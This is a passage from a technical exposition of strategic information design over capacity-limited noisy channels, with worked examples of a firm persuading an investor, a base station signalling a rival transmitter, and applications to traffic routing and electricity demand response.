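1/2 = λ · 7/8 + (1 − λ) q

H(1/4) = λ H(7/8) + (1 − λ) H(q)

The first gives λ = (1/2 − q) / (7/8 − q). In the second, H(1/4) = 0.8113 and H(7/8) = 0.5436. Setting q = 0.340 gives λ = 0.2991 and an average entropy of 0.8108, slightly too low. Setting q = 0.341 gives λ = 0.2978 and an average entropy of 0.8120, slightly too high, so the solution lies between them, at q ≈ 0.340 and λ ≈ 0.298. The firm therefore gets about 0.298 per project, a little over half of what it would get with a perfect channel.

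By the splitting lemma, the code labels as "good" about 52% of good projects and 7.5% of bad ones. About 34% of the refused projects are good, compared with none over a perfect channel. Making the investor certain that a project is bad takes many bits, and the firm gains more by using them to get other projects funded. The investor is still only just willing to fund, so its expected utility remains 0.

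### Half as many messages as projects

A shortage of messages has similar effects. Suppose the channel is perfect but the firm can send only one bit for every two projects. It could describe half the projects with its usual code and say nothing about the others. The investor would then fund 4/7 of the described half, or 2/7 ≈ 0.286 of all projects.

Le Treust and Tomala show that the firm does better by pairing projects and sending one label for each pair. The firm labels a pair "good" with probability 1 if both projects are good, 1/6 if exactly one is, and 0 if neither is. The label "good" has probability 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/3. Given that label, both projects are good with probability 3/4, only the first with probability 1/8, and only the second with probability 1/8. Each project is therefore good with probability 3/4 + 1/8 = 7/8, so the investor funds both. The firm gets 1/3 per project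 on average.

Describing half the projects gives the investor an average of 0.345 bits per project, but many of those bits are wasted on making the investor certain that some projects are bad. Pairing gives the investor only 0.221 bits about each project, less than half of the 0.5 available, but wastes none of them. It produces the beliefs 7/8 and 5/16, which are the two the firm would choose if it could convey only 0.221 bits about each project.

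Longer blocks deliver nearly all of them. The equations are the same as before, except that the average entropy must now equal 1/2:

1/2 = λ · 7/8 + (1 − λ) q

1/2 = λ H(7/8) + (1 − λ) H(q)

Trying q = 0.095 gives λ = 0.405/0.780 = 0.519 and an average entropy of 0.519 × 0.544 + 0.481 × 0.453 = 0.500. The limit is therefore about 0.519.

A binary symmetric channel that flips each bit with probability about 0.11, used once per project, has the same capacity of half a bit, so the same limit applies. But it does much better with simple codes, as the table shows.

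| Channel | Bits per project | Firm's payoff with simple codes | Limit with long blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 1/4, one use per project | 0.189 | 0 with single bits, 0.161 with repetition | 0.298 |
| Perfect, one use per two projects | 0.5 | 0.286 singly, 0.333 in pairs | 0.519 |
| Noise 0.11, one use per project | 0.5 | 0.509 | 0.519 |
| Noise 0.05, one use per project | 0.714 | 0.543 | 0.571 |
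| Perfect, one use per project | 1 | 0.571 | 0.571 |

An encoder with only one problem can't use blocks, so the number of messages it has matters. Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, study this case for a noiseless channel with M messages. The encoder picks the best splitting into at most M beliefs, each of which can be arbitrarily precise. They prove that one more message raises the encoder's payoff by at most a fraction 2/(M − 1), if its lowest possible payoff is set to 0.

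They also study games in which the decoder leaves a safe default only when it is confident enough about the source symbol. Suppose there are eight equally likely symbols, the decoder must be almost certain of the symbol to leave the default, and the encoder's payoff is 1 whenever it does. With seven messages, the encoder can identify six symbols but must use the last message for the other two. The decoder keeps the default after that message, so the encoder's expected payoff is about 6/8. An eighth message raises this to 1, the largest gain the bound allows. If the encoder could link many such problems, seven messages per problem would give it log₂ 7 = 2.81 of the 3 bits needed for full disclosure, and its payoff per problem would be about 2.81/3 = 0.94.

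### Unused capacity and the price of a bit

In the firm's unrestricted optimum, only the label "good" leaves the investor uncertain, so the code uses 1 − 4/7 × 0.544 ≈ 0.69 bits per project. A perfect channel used once per project carries 1 bit. The firm leaves the other 0.31 bits unused because using them to report honestly would lower its payoff. Le Treust and Tomala describe unused capacity as a distinctive feature of strategic coding.

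Below 0.69 bits, each additional bit has a value, which a Lagrange multiplier measures. Writing cav for the concave closure, Le Treust and Tomala prove that

B(P, c) = inf over t ≥ 0 of { cav(f + tH)(P) − t [H(P) − c] }.

The term tH rewards the encoder for leaving the decoder uncertain. For a given t, one draws the graph of f + tH and finds its concave closure at the prior, as in the unrestricted problem. At the right multiplier t*, the encoder's best payoff is

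Σ λ(w) f(p_w) − t* [I(U;W) − c].

If the encoder leaves capacity unused, t* is 0. If t* is positive, the encoder uses all its capacity, and t* is the marginal payoff of one more bit.

For the firm, the price comes from the line that touches the graph of f + tH at the beliefs q and 7/8:

t* = 1 / [H(q) + (7/8 − q) H′(q) − H(7/8)], where H′(q) = log₂((1 − q)/q).

When the firm has almost no capacity, q is close to 1/2 and extra capacity adds funded projects at a rate of 1/(1 − 0.544) ≈ 2.19 per bit. The rate falls to 1.12 at a capacity of 0.189 bits per project, to 0.41 at 0.5 bits, and to 0 at 0.69 bits. With a hundred projects and noise 1/4, one more bit for the whole batch would therefore get roughly one more project funded.

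The value of an extra bit also determines how an encoder divides a channel among different kinds of problem. Le Treust and Tomala extend the theorem to a mixture of known types, where the constraint applies to the average information over all of them. Suppose some of the firm's projects are safer, so that the investor would lose only 3 on a bad one and funds at a belief of 3/4. The first bits used to describe these projects yield 1/(1 − 0.811) ≈ 5.3 funded projects each. The firm should describe only the safer projects until the value of an extra bit there falls to 2.19, the value of the first bits used on the riskier ones. It should then divide any further capacity so that an extra bit is worth the same for both types.

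Other models build such a price into the payoffs from the start. In Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention, as Hébert and Woodford describe it, a decision maker's payoff falls in proportion to the mutual information between the state of the world and its own signal. *Costly Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2013) instead reduces the sender's payoff, in proportion to the expected fall in entropy from a fixed reference belief. In the courtroom example, a cost parameter of 2 lowers the conviction rate from 60% to 43%, and the prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge with a belief in guilt of either 0.15 or 0.5. The prosecutor no longer proves anyone innocent, for the same reason that the firm no longer proves projects bad. At a cost parameter of 10, the prosecutor does not investigate.

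The judge's expected utility is the same at every cost, just as the investor gets 0 at every capacity when the firm uses its best code. But Gentzkow and Kamenica construct a game in which a cost helps the receiver. The source has two features, and the receiver cares mainly about the first. The sender reveals only the second feature when information is free, but also reveals something about the first when there is a small cost.

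A limited channel can therefore make an encoder behave as if it faced a penalty for sending information. Unlike an ordinary penalty, this one applies only to bits beyond the capacity, and its size per bit, given by the multiplier on the capacity constraint, is not fixed in advance. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) notes that in constrained problems of this kind the multipliers depend on the prior. Le Treust and Tomala find that, as a result, the encoder's best payoff, which is concave in the prior when the channel has no limit, need not be concave when it has one. Information that reaches the decoder from elsewhere can then benefit the encoder on average, because it uses none of the encoder's capacity.

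### Why one more belief may be needed

A capacity limit adds one dimension to the geometric problem, because the splitting must match a target average entropy as well as the prior. The encoder may therefore need one more message than there are source symbols, though still no more than there are actions.

Le Treust and Tomala show this with two risky projects, exactly one of which is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The investor can fund either project or neither, with the same gain of 1 and loss of 7 as before. The firm gets 1 if the investor funds either project. Over a perfect channel, the firm can name the good project every time and get 1.

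With noise 1/4 and long blocks, the firm has 0.189 bits per problem. Let p be the probability that the first project is the good one. The investor funds the first project if p is above 7/8 and the second if p is below 1/8. If the investor's belief p were always either 1/8 or 7/8, a project would be funded every time, but this requires 1 − 0.544 = 0.456 bits per problem. With only two beliefs, the firm's best option is therefore to promote one of the projects as before, which gives it a payoff of 0.298.

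A third belief at 1/2, the prior, improves on this because it uses no bits. Suppose the firm produces the beliefs 1/8 and 7/8 with probability λ/2 each, and 1/2 with probability 1 − λ. The entropy equation is then

H(1/4) = (1 − λ) · 1 + λ H(7/8),

so λ = 0.189/0.456 ≈ 0.413. This is the firm's payoff, and it is about 38% higher than with two beliefs. The firm could get the same payoff by choosing 41% of the problems in advance, spending 0.456 bits on each and saying nothing about the rest. Concentrating on some problems is optimal here, although it was wasteful when the firm had half as many messages as projects.

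Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Constrained Information Design*, generalise the count to several constraints. With N source symbols and K constraints, the encoder needs at most N + K beliefs, and inequality constraints that do not bind do not count toward K.

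## Why a self-interested decoder follows the code

With long blocks at noise 1/4, the firm gets 0.298 per project only if the investor funds every project that the code labels "good". Shannon's theorem guarantees that the investor can recover the labels from the channel output. That is enough in Shannon's setting, where the decoder follows the designer's decoding rule. A self-interested investor instead uses the whole received block to calculate the probability that each project is good, and funds a project only if that probability exceeds 7/8.

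These probabilities can differ from the intended ones even when the labels have the right frequencies. Suppose the firm goes through its projects in order, labels the first seven good ones "good", gives the same label to the next bad one, and then starts again. It labels everything else "bad". Seven in eight of the projects labelled "good" are good, as the firm wants. But an investor who knows the code will refuse every eighth project labelled "good", because that one is always bad.

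Le Treust and Tomala therefore needed a code whose blocks reveal almost nothing beyond the labels. They found that a standard random code has this property if it contains no more codewords than necessary.

### The codebook

Suppose the encoder uses the channel once per source symbol and wants to produce the beliefs p_w with probabilities λ(w). The information I(U;W) in this splitting must be below the capacity C. The encoder picks a rate R = I(U;W) + η, where η is a small positive number and R is still below C. It then proceeds as follows:

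1. It draws 2 to the power nR message blocks at random, using the probabilities λ(w) for each symbol. It pairs each one with a random block of channel inputs, drawn from the input distribution that achieves capacity. The list of pairs is the *codebook*.
2. When it sees the source block, it looks for a message block that is *jointly typical* with it. This means that each pair of source symbol u and message w occurs with a frequency close to λ(w) p_w(u).
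3. It sends the input block paired with that message block.

A decoder that wanted to recover the message block could look for an input block that is jointly typical with the channel output. The codebook might contain no message block that matches the source, but this becomes unlikely in long blocks because R exceeds I(U;W). Several input blocks might also match the output, but this becomes unlikely because R is below C. Both probabilities are small on average over random codebooks, so at least one codebook makes both small, and the encoder announces that codebook in advance.

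For a hundred projects at noise 1/4, the codebook has just under half a million entries, and about 30 of the 100 labels in each entry are "good". The labels are used only to build the code. Neither player's utility depends on them, and the investor never has to recover them.

### What the decoder believes

The new part of the proof compares the decoder's actual posterior for each source symbol with the target belief p_w. It measures the gap by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

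D(p‖q) = Σᵤ p(u) log₂ [p(u)/q(u)],

which is 0 if the beliefs p and q are the same and positive otherwise. When the code works without error, the average divergence over the block is small for the following reasons:

1. The average divergence equals the average of log₂(1/p_w(u)) over the block, minus the average entropy of the decoder's actual posteriors.
2. Because the source and message blocks are jointly typical, the average of log₂(1/p_w(u)) is at most H(U|W) + δ. Here H(U|W) is the uncertainty that the encoder wants to leave, and δ is a small tolerance.
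3. The decoder's actual uncertainty cannot be much lower than that. The source block starts with nH(U) bits of uncertainty. The channel output can at most reveal which codebook entry the encoder chose, and this removes no more than nR bits. The average entropy of the posteriors is therefore at least H(U) − R.
4. The average divergence is then at most H(U|W) + δ − H(U) + R. This equals R − I(U;W) + δ, or η + δ.

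Allowing for coding errors, Le Treust and Tomala obtain the bound

η + δ + 2/n + 2 log₂|𝒰| · P(error),

where |𝒰| is the number of possible source symbols. The encoder can make the whole bound as small as it likes by choosing small tolerances and long blocks.

The decoder can recover the labels at any rate between I(U;W) and C, but controlling its beliefs requires a rate close to I(U;W), because extra codewords can carry extra information. Over a perfect binary channel, for example, the firm's best code needs about 0.69 bits per project. If the firm used the channel's full capacity, with a codebook of 2ⁿ entries, its choice among matching entries could reveal up to 0.31 bits per project that it wants to withhold.

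A small average divergence also means that few positions can have a large one. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence at a position is at most α²/(2 ln 2), the probabilities in the decoder's belief differ from those in the target by at most α in total. The decoder's belief is therefore close to the target at all but a small share γ of positions. Because the decoder's utility is an average over positions, its choice of action at each position depends only on its belief about that position's symbol. Where that belief is close to the target, the decoder takes the recommended action if that action is strictly best at the target and at all nearby beliefs.

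The encoder's payoff then differs from its target by at most the encoder's largest absolute utility multiplied by the sum of α + 2γ + δ and the probability that a block misses these tolerances.

### Why the target must not be a tie

The firm can't aim for a belief of exactly 7/8, because the code only brings beliefs close to their targets. Some would land just below 7/8, at 0.874 for example, and the investor would refuse those projects even if it breaks ties in the firm's favour, since a tie occurs only at exactly 7/8.

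If the firm aims for a belief of 0.885 instead, the investor funds a project labelled "good" as long as its belief is within 0.01 of that target. At noise 1/4, this margin lowers the firm's limiting payoff from 0.298 to 0.286, because the higher belief takes more bits to produce and occurs less often. With longer blocks, the firm can use a smaller margin and get closer to 0.298.

The blocks may have to be very long. The bounds above guarantee that beliefs stay within 0.01 of their targets at 99% of positions on average only if the average divergence is below about 0.000003 bits. The 2/n term alone then requires blocks of about 700,000 projects. The bounds are loose, so a good code might work with much shorter blocks.

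Le Treust and Tomala prove that such margins do not reduce the encoder's payoff in the limit if the decoder breaks ties against the encoder. Any splitting that fits the channel can be adjusted by an arbitrarily small amount so that it uses strictly less than the capacity and avoids ties. Moving every belief slightly towards the prior reduces the information the splitting needs, and a further small shift moves the beliefs off the ties. The encoder's payoff does not drop when a belief moves away from a tie, because the decoder was already choosing the best response that is worst for the encoder.

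Some ties are unavoidable. For example, the judge described earlier was indifferent between two sentences at every belief. The proof still works for the robust payoff, because a judge who always breaks ties against the prosecutor chooses the same sentence at every belief near the target.

If the decoder breaks ties in the encoder's favour, the capacity formula might overstate what codes can achieve. Le Treust and Tomala show that this can happen only if the best splitting uses the whole capacity and the decoder faces a tie at every belief in the splitting. A slight change in the decoder's utilities would keep both conditions from holding at once.

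### A decoder with its own observation

A decoder often has some information of its own. For example, the second access point might roughly measure the interference before it receives a message from the first. Let Z be an observation, correlated with the source symbol U, that only the decoder sees. The pairs (U, Z) are independent from one position to the next. *Strategic Communication with Side Information at the Decoder* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2019) extends the proof to this case, again with an encoder that commits first.

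The code they use comes from Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv, who showed in 1976 how a cooperating pair can save bits when the decoder has an observation. Neri Merhav and Shlomo Shamai extended the result to noisy channels in 2003. In *Wyner–Ziv coding*, the encoder sorts the message blocks into bins and sends only the number of the bin containing its chosen block. The decoder then searches that bin for the block that is jointly typical with its own observations.

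The codebook needs slightly more than I(U;W) bits per symbol to match the source. The decoder's observations can pick out the right block as long as each bin holds fewer than about 2 to the power n·I(Z;W) blocks. The bin number therefore has to supply only the difference, which gives the constraint

I(U;W|Z) = I(U;W) − I(Z;W) ≤ C.

The equality holds because the encoder never sees Z, so the message depends on Z only through U.

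A self-interested decoder again ends up with nearly the intended beliefs. The proof counts bits as before, but also accounts for what Z reveals, and bounds the average divergence by η + 2δ + 2/n + 2 log₂|𝒰| · P(error). No code can achieve more than the resulting payoff, because the earlier upper bound still applies if one counts the decoder's observations at all other positions as part of the message W.

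The encoder no longer knows what the decoder believes after a message. Suppose the message alone would lead to the belief q. After also observing z, the decoder holds the belief

q(u) P(z|u) / Σᵤ′ q(u′) P(z|u′).

The encoder knows how likely each z is, so it can compute its average utility for every q. It then finds the best splitting from the concave closure of that average, subject to the capacity constraint.

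Each message now specifies a recommended action for every possible observation. With two actions and two observations, there are four possible sets of recommendations. As in the case without Z, the encoder needs at most one more message than there are source symbols, so three messages are enough for a binary source.

### When the observation helps the encoder

The saving in bits helps the encoder, but the observation can also reveal what the encoder would rather hide.

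Le Treust and Tomala give an example in which the decoder's observation usually hurts the encoder. The source is good or bad with equal probability. The encoder gets 1 whenever the decoder accepts, and the decoder accepts only if it believes the source is good with probability above 0.6. The decoder's observation is favourable with probability 0.9 when the source is good and 0.3 when it is bad.

Without the observation, an encoder with ample capacity gets 0.5/0.6 = 5/6, or about 0.833. With it, the encoder gets only about 0.64. The best code uses two messages:

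- The weaker message, sent 71% of the time, would by itself lead to a belief of 1/3. A favourable observation raises this to 0.6, and the decoder accepts. An unfavourable one leads it to refuse.
- The stronger message, sent 29% of the time, would by itself lead to a belief of 0.913. Even an unfavourable observation leaves the decoder at 0.6, so it always accepts.

In both cases the encoder aims slightly higher to avoid the tie. It needs a much stronger message than it otherwise would, because it must allow for an unfavourable observation that it can't see.

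The decoder's observation saves bits in this example too, since the code reveals 0.22 bits about the source but only 0.14 of them have to pass through the channel. With a capacity of 0.1 bits, the encoder's payoff falls only slightly, to about 0.63 with two messages. But the encoder would get about 0.765 at that capacity if the decoder had no observation.

The comparison reverses when the channel is very poor. With no channel, the decoder never accepts under the prior, so the encoder gets 0. If the decoder has the observation, a favourable result, which occurs 60% of the time, alone raises its belief to 0.75. The observation helps this encoder at capacities below about 0.04 bits per symbol and hurts it above about 0.06.

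### Two messages or three

Le Treust and Tomala also solve an example that Wyner and Ziv introduced, the *doubly symmetric binary source*. The source is a fair bit, and the decoder observes a copy of it that is wrong with probability 0.3. Both players want the decoder to reproduce the source and count each error as a loss of 1. The players have no conflict of interest, but the example shows why a binary source can need a third message.

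| Capacity (bits per symbol) | Error rate without the observation | Error rate with it | Messages needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.243 | 0.210 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.146 | 0.121 | 2 |
| 0.881 | 0.016 | 0 | 2 |

At a capacity of 0.2, the three messages mean "output 0", "output 1" and "use your own observation". The encoder uses about 0.343 bits per symbol on 58% of the symbols, which lowers their error rate to 0.145. It sends no information for the other 42%, so the decoder relies on its own observation, which is wrong 30% of the time. The overall error rate is 0.210, compared with 0.222 if the encoder spread its bits evenly over all the symbols.

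Above a capacity of about 0.343 bits, the encoder can describe every symbol well enough, so it stops using the third message. Above 0.881 bits, which is the uncertainty remaining after the observation, the decoder makes no errors.

Three messages can also be optimal when the players' goals differ. In another of their examples, the encoder's goal is still accurate outputs, but the decoder incurs an extra penalty of 0.75 whenever it outputs 1. The decoder therefore outputs 1 only when its belief that the source is 1 exceeds 7/8. Its observation is 1 with probability 0.5 when the source is 1 and 0.05 when the source is 0.

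With a capacity of 0.2 bits, the observation reduces the encoder's error rate from 0.267 to 0.172. The encoder recommends 0 for 13% of symbols and 1 for 25%, and tells the decoder to copy its observation for the other 62%. The observation is more useful here than in the example with the 0.6 threshold, because this encoder would disclose the source completely if it had enough capacity. The decoder would then make no errors with or without the observation.

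### Long blocks, shared knowledge and correlated sources

The proof shows that good codes exist, but random codebooks are impractical. At noise 1/4, an encoder handling a thousand projects would have to search a codebook of more than 10⁵⁶ entries for a match. A device would need a structured code that it can search efficiently and that also keeps the decoder's beliefs close to their targets. A code can have a low decoding error and still fail to do this, as in the example of the firm's ordered labels.

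The decoder must also know the code, the channel and the source distribution, since it uses all three to calculate its beliefs. If it suspects that the encoder has departed from the announced codebook, its beliefs can differ from the targets even when it recovers every label. The proof also requires the decoder's utility to be an average over positions. For instance, an investor with money for only ten projects would compare projects with each other, so a belief above 7/8 would no longer guarantee funding.

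Finally, the source symbols must be independent. If good projects tend to come in runs, the investor also learns about neighbouring projects from each label, so the same label can lead to different beliefs at different points in the sequence. Le Treust and Tomala left this case open in 2019. Standard coding methods exist for many correlated sources, but the encoder would also have to control how the decoder's beliefs about neighbouring symbols affect each other.

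## A worked device example: a base station informing a rival transmitter

Le Treust and Tomala apply their theorem to two radio transmitters that share two frequency bands, each with its own base station. The second transmitter must split its power between the bands without information about the strength of the radio links. A base station has this information and can signal to the second transmitter, but its goal is to protect the first transmitter's data rate. The base station is the encoder, and the second transmitter is the decoder. The source is the set of link strengths, and the action v is the share of power the second transmitter puts on the first band.

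### Gains and utilities

The link strengths, or *gains*, are equally likely to be set A or set B. The gain gᵢⱼ applies to the signal from transmitter i on band j.

| Link | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| g₁₁: first transmitter, first band | 1.1878 | 0.1811 |
| g₁₂: first transmitter, second band | 1.1566 | 1.4475 |
| g₂₁: second transmitter, first band | 0.8407 | 0.0717 |
| g₂₂: second transmitter, second band | 0.6293 | 0.6858 |

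Each transmitter has a total power of 1, and the noise on each band also has power 1. The first transmitter always puts 0.16 of its power on the first band and 0.84 on the second. The second transmitter chooses v from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Its utility is its data rate, summed over the two bands:

φ₂(g,v) = ln[1 + v g₂₁ / (1 + 0.16 g₁₁)] + ln[1 + (1 − v) g₂₂ / (1 + 0.84 g₁₂)]

In each term, the numerator is the strength of the transmitter's own signal, and the denominator is the noise plus the interference from the other transmitter. The base station's utility is the first transmitter's rate, in which the two signals swap places:

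φ₁(g,v) = ln[1 + 0.16 g₁₁ / (1 + v g₂₁)] + ln[1 + 0.84 g₁₂ / (1 + (1 − v) g₂₂)]

These formulas differ from the printed ones in two ways. Le Treust and Tomala write base-2 logarithms, but their published values fit natural logarithms, which give rates in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). They also print g₁₂ where the first term of φ₁ needs g₂₁, the gain of the interfering signal. The formulas above give these utilities:

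| Share v on the first band | Transmitter, set A | Transmitter, set B | Base station, set A | Base station, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.277 | 0.270 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 | 0.226 | 0.653 | 0.617 |
| 0.5 | 0.451 | 0.178 | 0.679 | 0.672 |
| 0.75 | 0.502 | 0.125 | 0.720 | 0.739 |
| 1 | 0.534 | 0.067 | 0.777 | 0.822 |

The base station wants v = 1 under both sets of gains, because the first transmitter has most of its power on the second band and interference does more harm there. The second transmitter also wants v = 1 under set A, but under set B its link on the first band is so weak that it prefers to put all its power on the second. The base station is in much the same position as the firm, except that the transmitter can also split its power between the bands.

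### The transmitter's response and the best signal

Let p be the transmitter's belief that set A holds. Moving from v = 0.75 to v = 1 raises its payoff by 0.0325 under set A and lowers it by 0.0581 under set B. The two choices have equal expected payoffs when 0.0325p = 0.0581(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6415. The other switching points follow in the same way.

| Belief in set A | Transmitter's best v | Base station's utility at the start of the range | Straight line from belief 0 to 0.6415 |
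|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.303 | 0 | 0.572 | 0.572 |
| 0.303 to 0.395 | 0.25 | 0.628 | 0.676 |
| 0.395 to 0.506 | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.708 |
| 0.506 to 0.6415 | 0.75 | 0.729 | 0.747 |
| 0.6415 to 1 | 1 | 0.793 | 0.793 |

The base station's utility jumps each time the transmitter moves more power to the first band. The last column shows the average utility the base station could get at each belief by splitting that belief between 0 and 0.6415. These averages lie on a straight line. The utility stays below this line after each intermediate jump, and beyond 0.6415 it declines slowly to 0.777. The line is therefore part of the concave closure, and the best posteriors are 0 and 0.6415.

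With a prior of one half, the belief 0.6415 occurs with probability 0.5/0.6415 = 0.779. The splitting lemma gives a code in which the base station always sends "use the first band" under set A. Under set B, it sends the same message 56% of the time and otherwise reveals that set B holds. As with the firm, the base station should aim slightly above the switching point. Aiming for 0.65 lowers its utility only from 0.744 to 0.742, whereas if it aimed exactly at the switching point, a transmitter that stays at v = 0.75 when indifferent would lower it to 0.692.

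| Signal | Base station's utility | Transmitter's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.676 | 0.314 |
| Full disclosure | 0.674 | 0.402 |
| Best signal | 0.744 | 0.346 |

Full disclosure is slightly worse for the base station than silence. An uninformed transmitter splits its power evenly. Compared with that even split, full disclosure raises the base station's utility by 0.098 under set A but lowers it by 0.101 under set B. The best signal gives the base station 10.4% more utility than full disclosure. Le Treust and Tomala report a 9.1% improvement, which doesn't match their rounded values of 0.74 and 0.67.

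The transmitter also gains from the best signal, unlike the investor, who is only just willing to leave its default. When told "use the first band", the transmitter is indifferent between 0.75 and 1, but it strictly prefers both to its default of 0.5. The sum of the two utilities is slightly higher under the best signal (1.090) than under full disclosure (1.076), because the signal steers the transmitter away from the band that the first transmitter mostly uses.

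### The same game over a noisy link

Now suppose the base station's signal passes through the binary symmetric channel with noise 1/4. With one channel use per draw of the gains, the base station can no longer make the transmitter certain of set B. If it keeps 0.6415 as the higher belief, the lower belief must be at least about 0.301. At that belief the transmitter still puts all its power on the second band, and the base station gets only 0.710.

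The base station does better by revealing less. Its best one-use code produces beliefs of 0.395 and 0.6415, so the transmitter splits its power evenly after one output and puts it all on the first band after the other. To produce these beliefs, the base station sends the favourable bit 59% of the time under set A and 11% under set B, which gives it 0.725. Reporting the gains honestly with the same bit would give it 0.689. That is still more than it would get from honest reporting over a perfect link, because the noise hides some of what the base station would rather not reveal.

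Encoding many draws together raises the limit. By the capacity theorem, the channel then restricts only the number of bits per draw. The best signal over a perfect link uses 0.266 bits per draw, too many for this channel, which carries 0.189. With two messages, the base station does best by inducing beliefs of about 0.089 and 0.6415, which give it a payoff of 0.738. A third message raises the payoff to 0.740, with beliefs of about 0.02, 0.506 and 0.6415. The middle belief is so close to the prior that inducing it uses almost no bits, but it still moves the transmitter from v = 0.5 to v = 0.75.

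Le Treust and Tomala report 0.72 for one use and 0.73 for blocks of two-message codes, which appear to be the same results truncated to two decimal places. They note that the channel makes full disclosure impossible in both cases.

Noise does much less damage here than in the firm's case, where single bits at the same noise level got no projects funded. The base station keeps about 72% of its gain over silence with one use of the channel, and 93% with long blocks and three messages. Even when the base station can't make the transmitter certain of anything, it can still move the transmitter by a step or two, whereas the investor has no intermediate option.

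A base station that learns the gains only as they occur can't use block coding, but it could still use the one-use code and would lose only about 0.015 compared with block coding.

### Traffic, sensors and electricity demand

Road traffic is a close parallel, since an informed authority can influence which routes drivers take. *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* (Wu and Amin, 2019) models two parallel routes, one of which has an uncertain travel cost. The authority sends a noisy signal about that cost to some of the drivers and wants to limit the traffic above a threshold on one route. Its best signal reduces this excess to the minimum achievable as long as enough drivers receive it, even if others don't.

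*An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (Zhu and Savla, 2022) tested whether people follow such advice. In the experiment, 33 students each chose among three routes 100 times. A computer recommended routes using a policy that drivers have reason to obey. In the model, if all drivers obey, total travel cost is about 13% lower than in the equilibrium without recommendations. The students followed about 87% of the recommendations. This is weak evidence about ordinary drivers because the other drivers were simulated, and the instructions told students to follow recommendations more often when previous participants had rated them highly. Part of the students' pay also depended on choosing as earlier participants had.

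In *Estimation with Strategic Sensors* (Farokhi, Teixeira and Langbort, 2014), the receiver wants an accurate estimate, but the sensors have goals of their own because each one's cost function includes an extra term that depends on its private information. In the equilibrium constructed in the paper, the estimate gets worse as the number of sensors grows. It improves with more sensors if they copy each other's strategies.

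In electricity grids, consumers are the informed players. An aggregator, which schedules flexible loads such as heating and car charging, needs to know how urgently each household wants power, but households may exaggerate. Larrousse, Beaude and Lasaulce were the first to model this as strategic communication, in *Crawford-Sobel meet Lloyd-Max on the grid* (2014). They linked the households' coarse reports to quantization, which rounds a signal to a few levels.

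*Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (Munif, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a tariff, which the aggregator announces before the households report. A household with private valuation ω gets ωx − αx²/2 − px from x units of power at tariff p, where α measures how quickly extra power loses value. The aggregator maximises the households' total benefit minus the cost of supply. Tariff payments cancel out of this total, so the tariff affects it only by changing what households have reason to report. The tariff that minimises the average squared conflict between the aggregator and the households it supplies equals the expected marginal cost of supply when the aggregator knows all the valuations.

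With this tariff and 15 simulated consumers, two possible messages per consumer recover 71.3% of the welfare gain that full information would bring, and twelve recover 98.6%. These figures assume that the consumers settle on an informative equilibrium. When Munif and colleagues drew the number of messages for each consumer at random, from one to twelve, the median recovery was 87.9%.

They also compared strategic reporting with two simpler schemes, using three consumers. In one, the aggregator believed every report, and in the other, households chose their own consumption at the posted price. At the best tariff, the aggregator that believed every report recovered 97.4% of the gain, compared with 93.8% for one that allowed for exaggeration. But when the tariff was up to 15% too high or too low, both simpler schemes could do far worse than no communication. Strategic reporting never did worse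 than no communication.

### What the base station must know and promise

The base station's calculation depends on a known prior. The prior probability of set A, 0.5, is just below 0.506, the point at which an uninformed transmitter would switch to v = 0.75. If it were 0.51 instead, the base station would get 0.729 by staying silent, and the best signal would improve on that by only 2.6% rather than 10.2%.

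The transmitter must also have the prior that the base station assumes. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 but the transmitter starts from a belief of 0.45. The message "use the first band" then raises its belief to only 0.594, so it chooses v = 0.75 and the base station gets 0.692. A code that works for every starting belief of 0.45 or more would give the base station 0.732. Full disclosure avoids this problem but gives the base station only 0.674.

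Hu and Ferguson (2026), in *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, study the same problem for route recommendations. They require that drivers be willing to obey under every prior within a given distance of the planner's own. Widening this range can raise but never lower the minimum travel time the planner can achieve. In one example, the planner can only recommend the first of two roads. In the first case, that road takes 0 units of time and the second road takes 2. In the other case, they take 2 and 1. Drivers obey only if they give the first case a probability of at least 1/3. If the planner's prior is exactly 1/3, drivers who think the first case even slightly less likely will disobey. If the planner can instead recommend the equilibrium traffic pattern for each case, drivers obey whatever their prior.

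The base station also needs to know the transmitter's utility function and options. The target of 0.6415 depends on the transmitter having only five power levels. If the transmitter could split its power in any proportion, it would put all of it on the first band only at a belief of 0.72 or more, and a code with 0.72 as its target would give the base station 0.723.

Finally, the code must be *binding*. Whenever set B holds and the code calls for revealing it, the base station could raise its utility from 0.572 to 0.822 by sending "use the first band" instead. A transmitter that expected this would learn nothing from the message and go back to splitting its power evenly. The base station prefers a higher v under both sets of gains, so without commitment it would always send whichever message produced the highest v and could do no better than by staying silent.

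## Quadratic costs and Gaussian signals

Devices often report measurements so that another device can estimate a quantity such as a position or a load. The decoder's usual cost is then the squared error (V − U)², and its best response is the posterior mean of the source. This estimate changes smoothly with the decoder's belief, unlike the actions of the investor or the second transmitter, which jump at a threshold belief. This smoothness makes the encoder-first game much easier to solve.

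Most of the results use the fact that the error U − V of the posterior mean V is uncorrelated with V, so E[UV] = E[V²], where E denotes an average. If the two were correlated, the decoder could reduce its error by rescaling its estimate.

### A fixed bias

An earlier example showed that a committed encoder reveals a uniform source exactly even if it wants the estimate to be U + b, where both players know b. The same holds for other distributions, because its expected cost is

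E[(V − U − b)²] = E[(V − U)²] − 2b E[V − U] + b².

The middle term is zero because the estimate equals the source on average, so the two players' costs differ only by the constant b². *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici, 2015) uses this argument to show that full disclosure is the Stackelberg equilibrium for any scalar source.

The encoder would use the same code regardless of the size of the bias, for example with b = 0.05 or b = 5.

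### A different sensitivity

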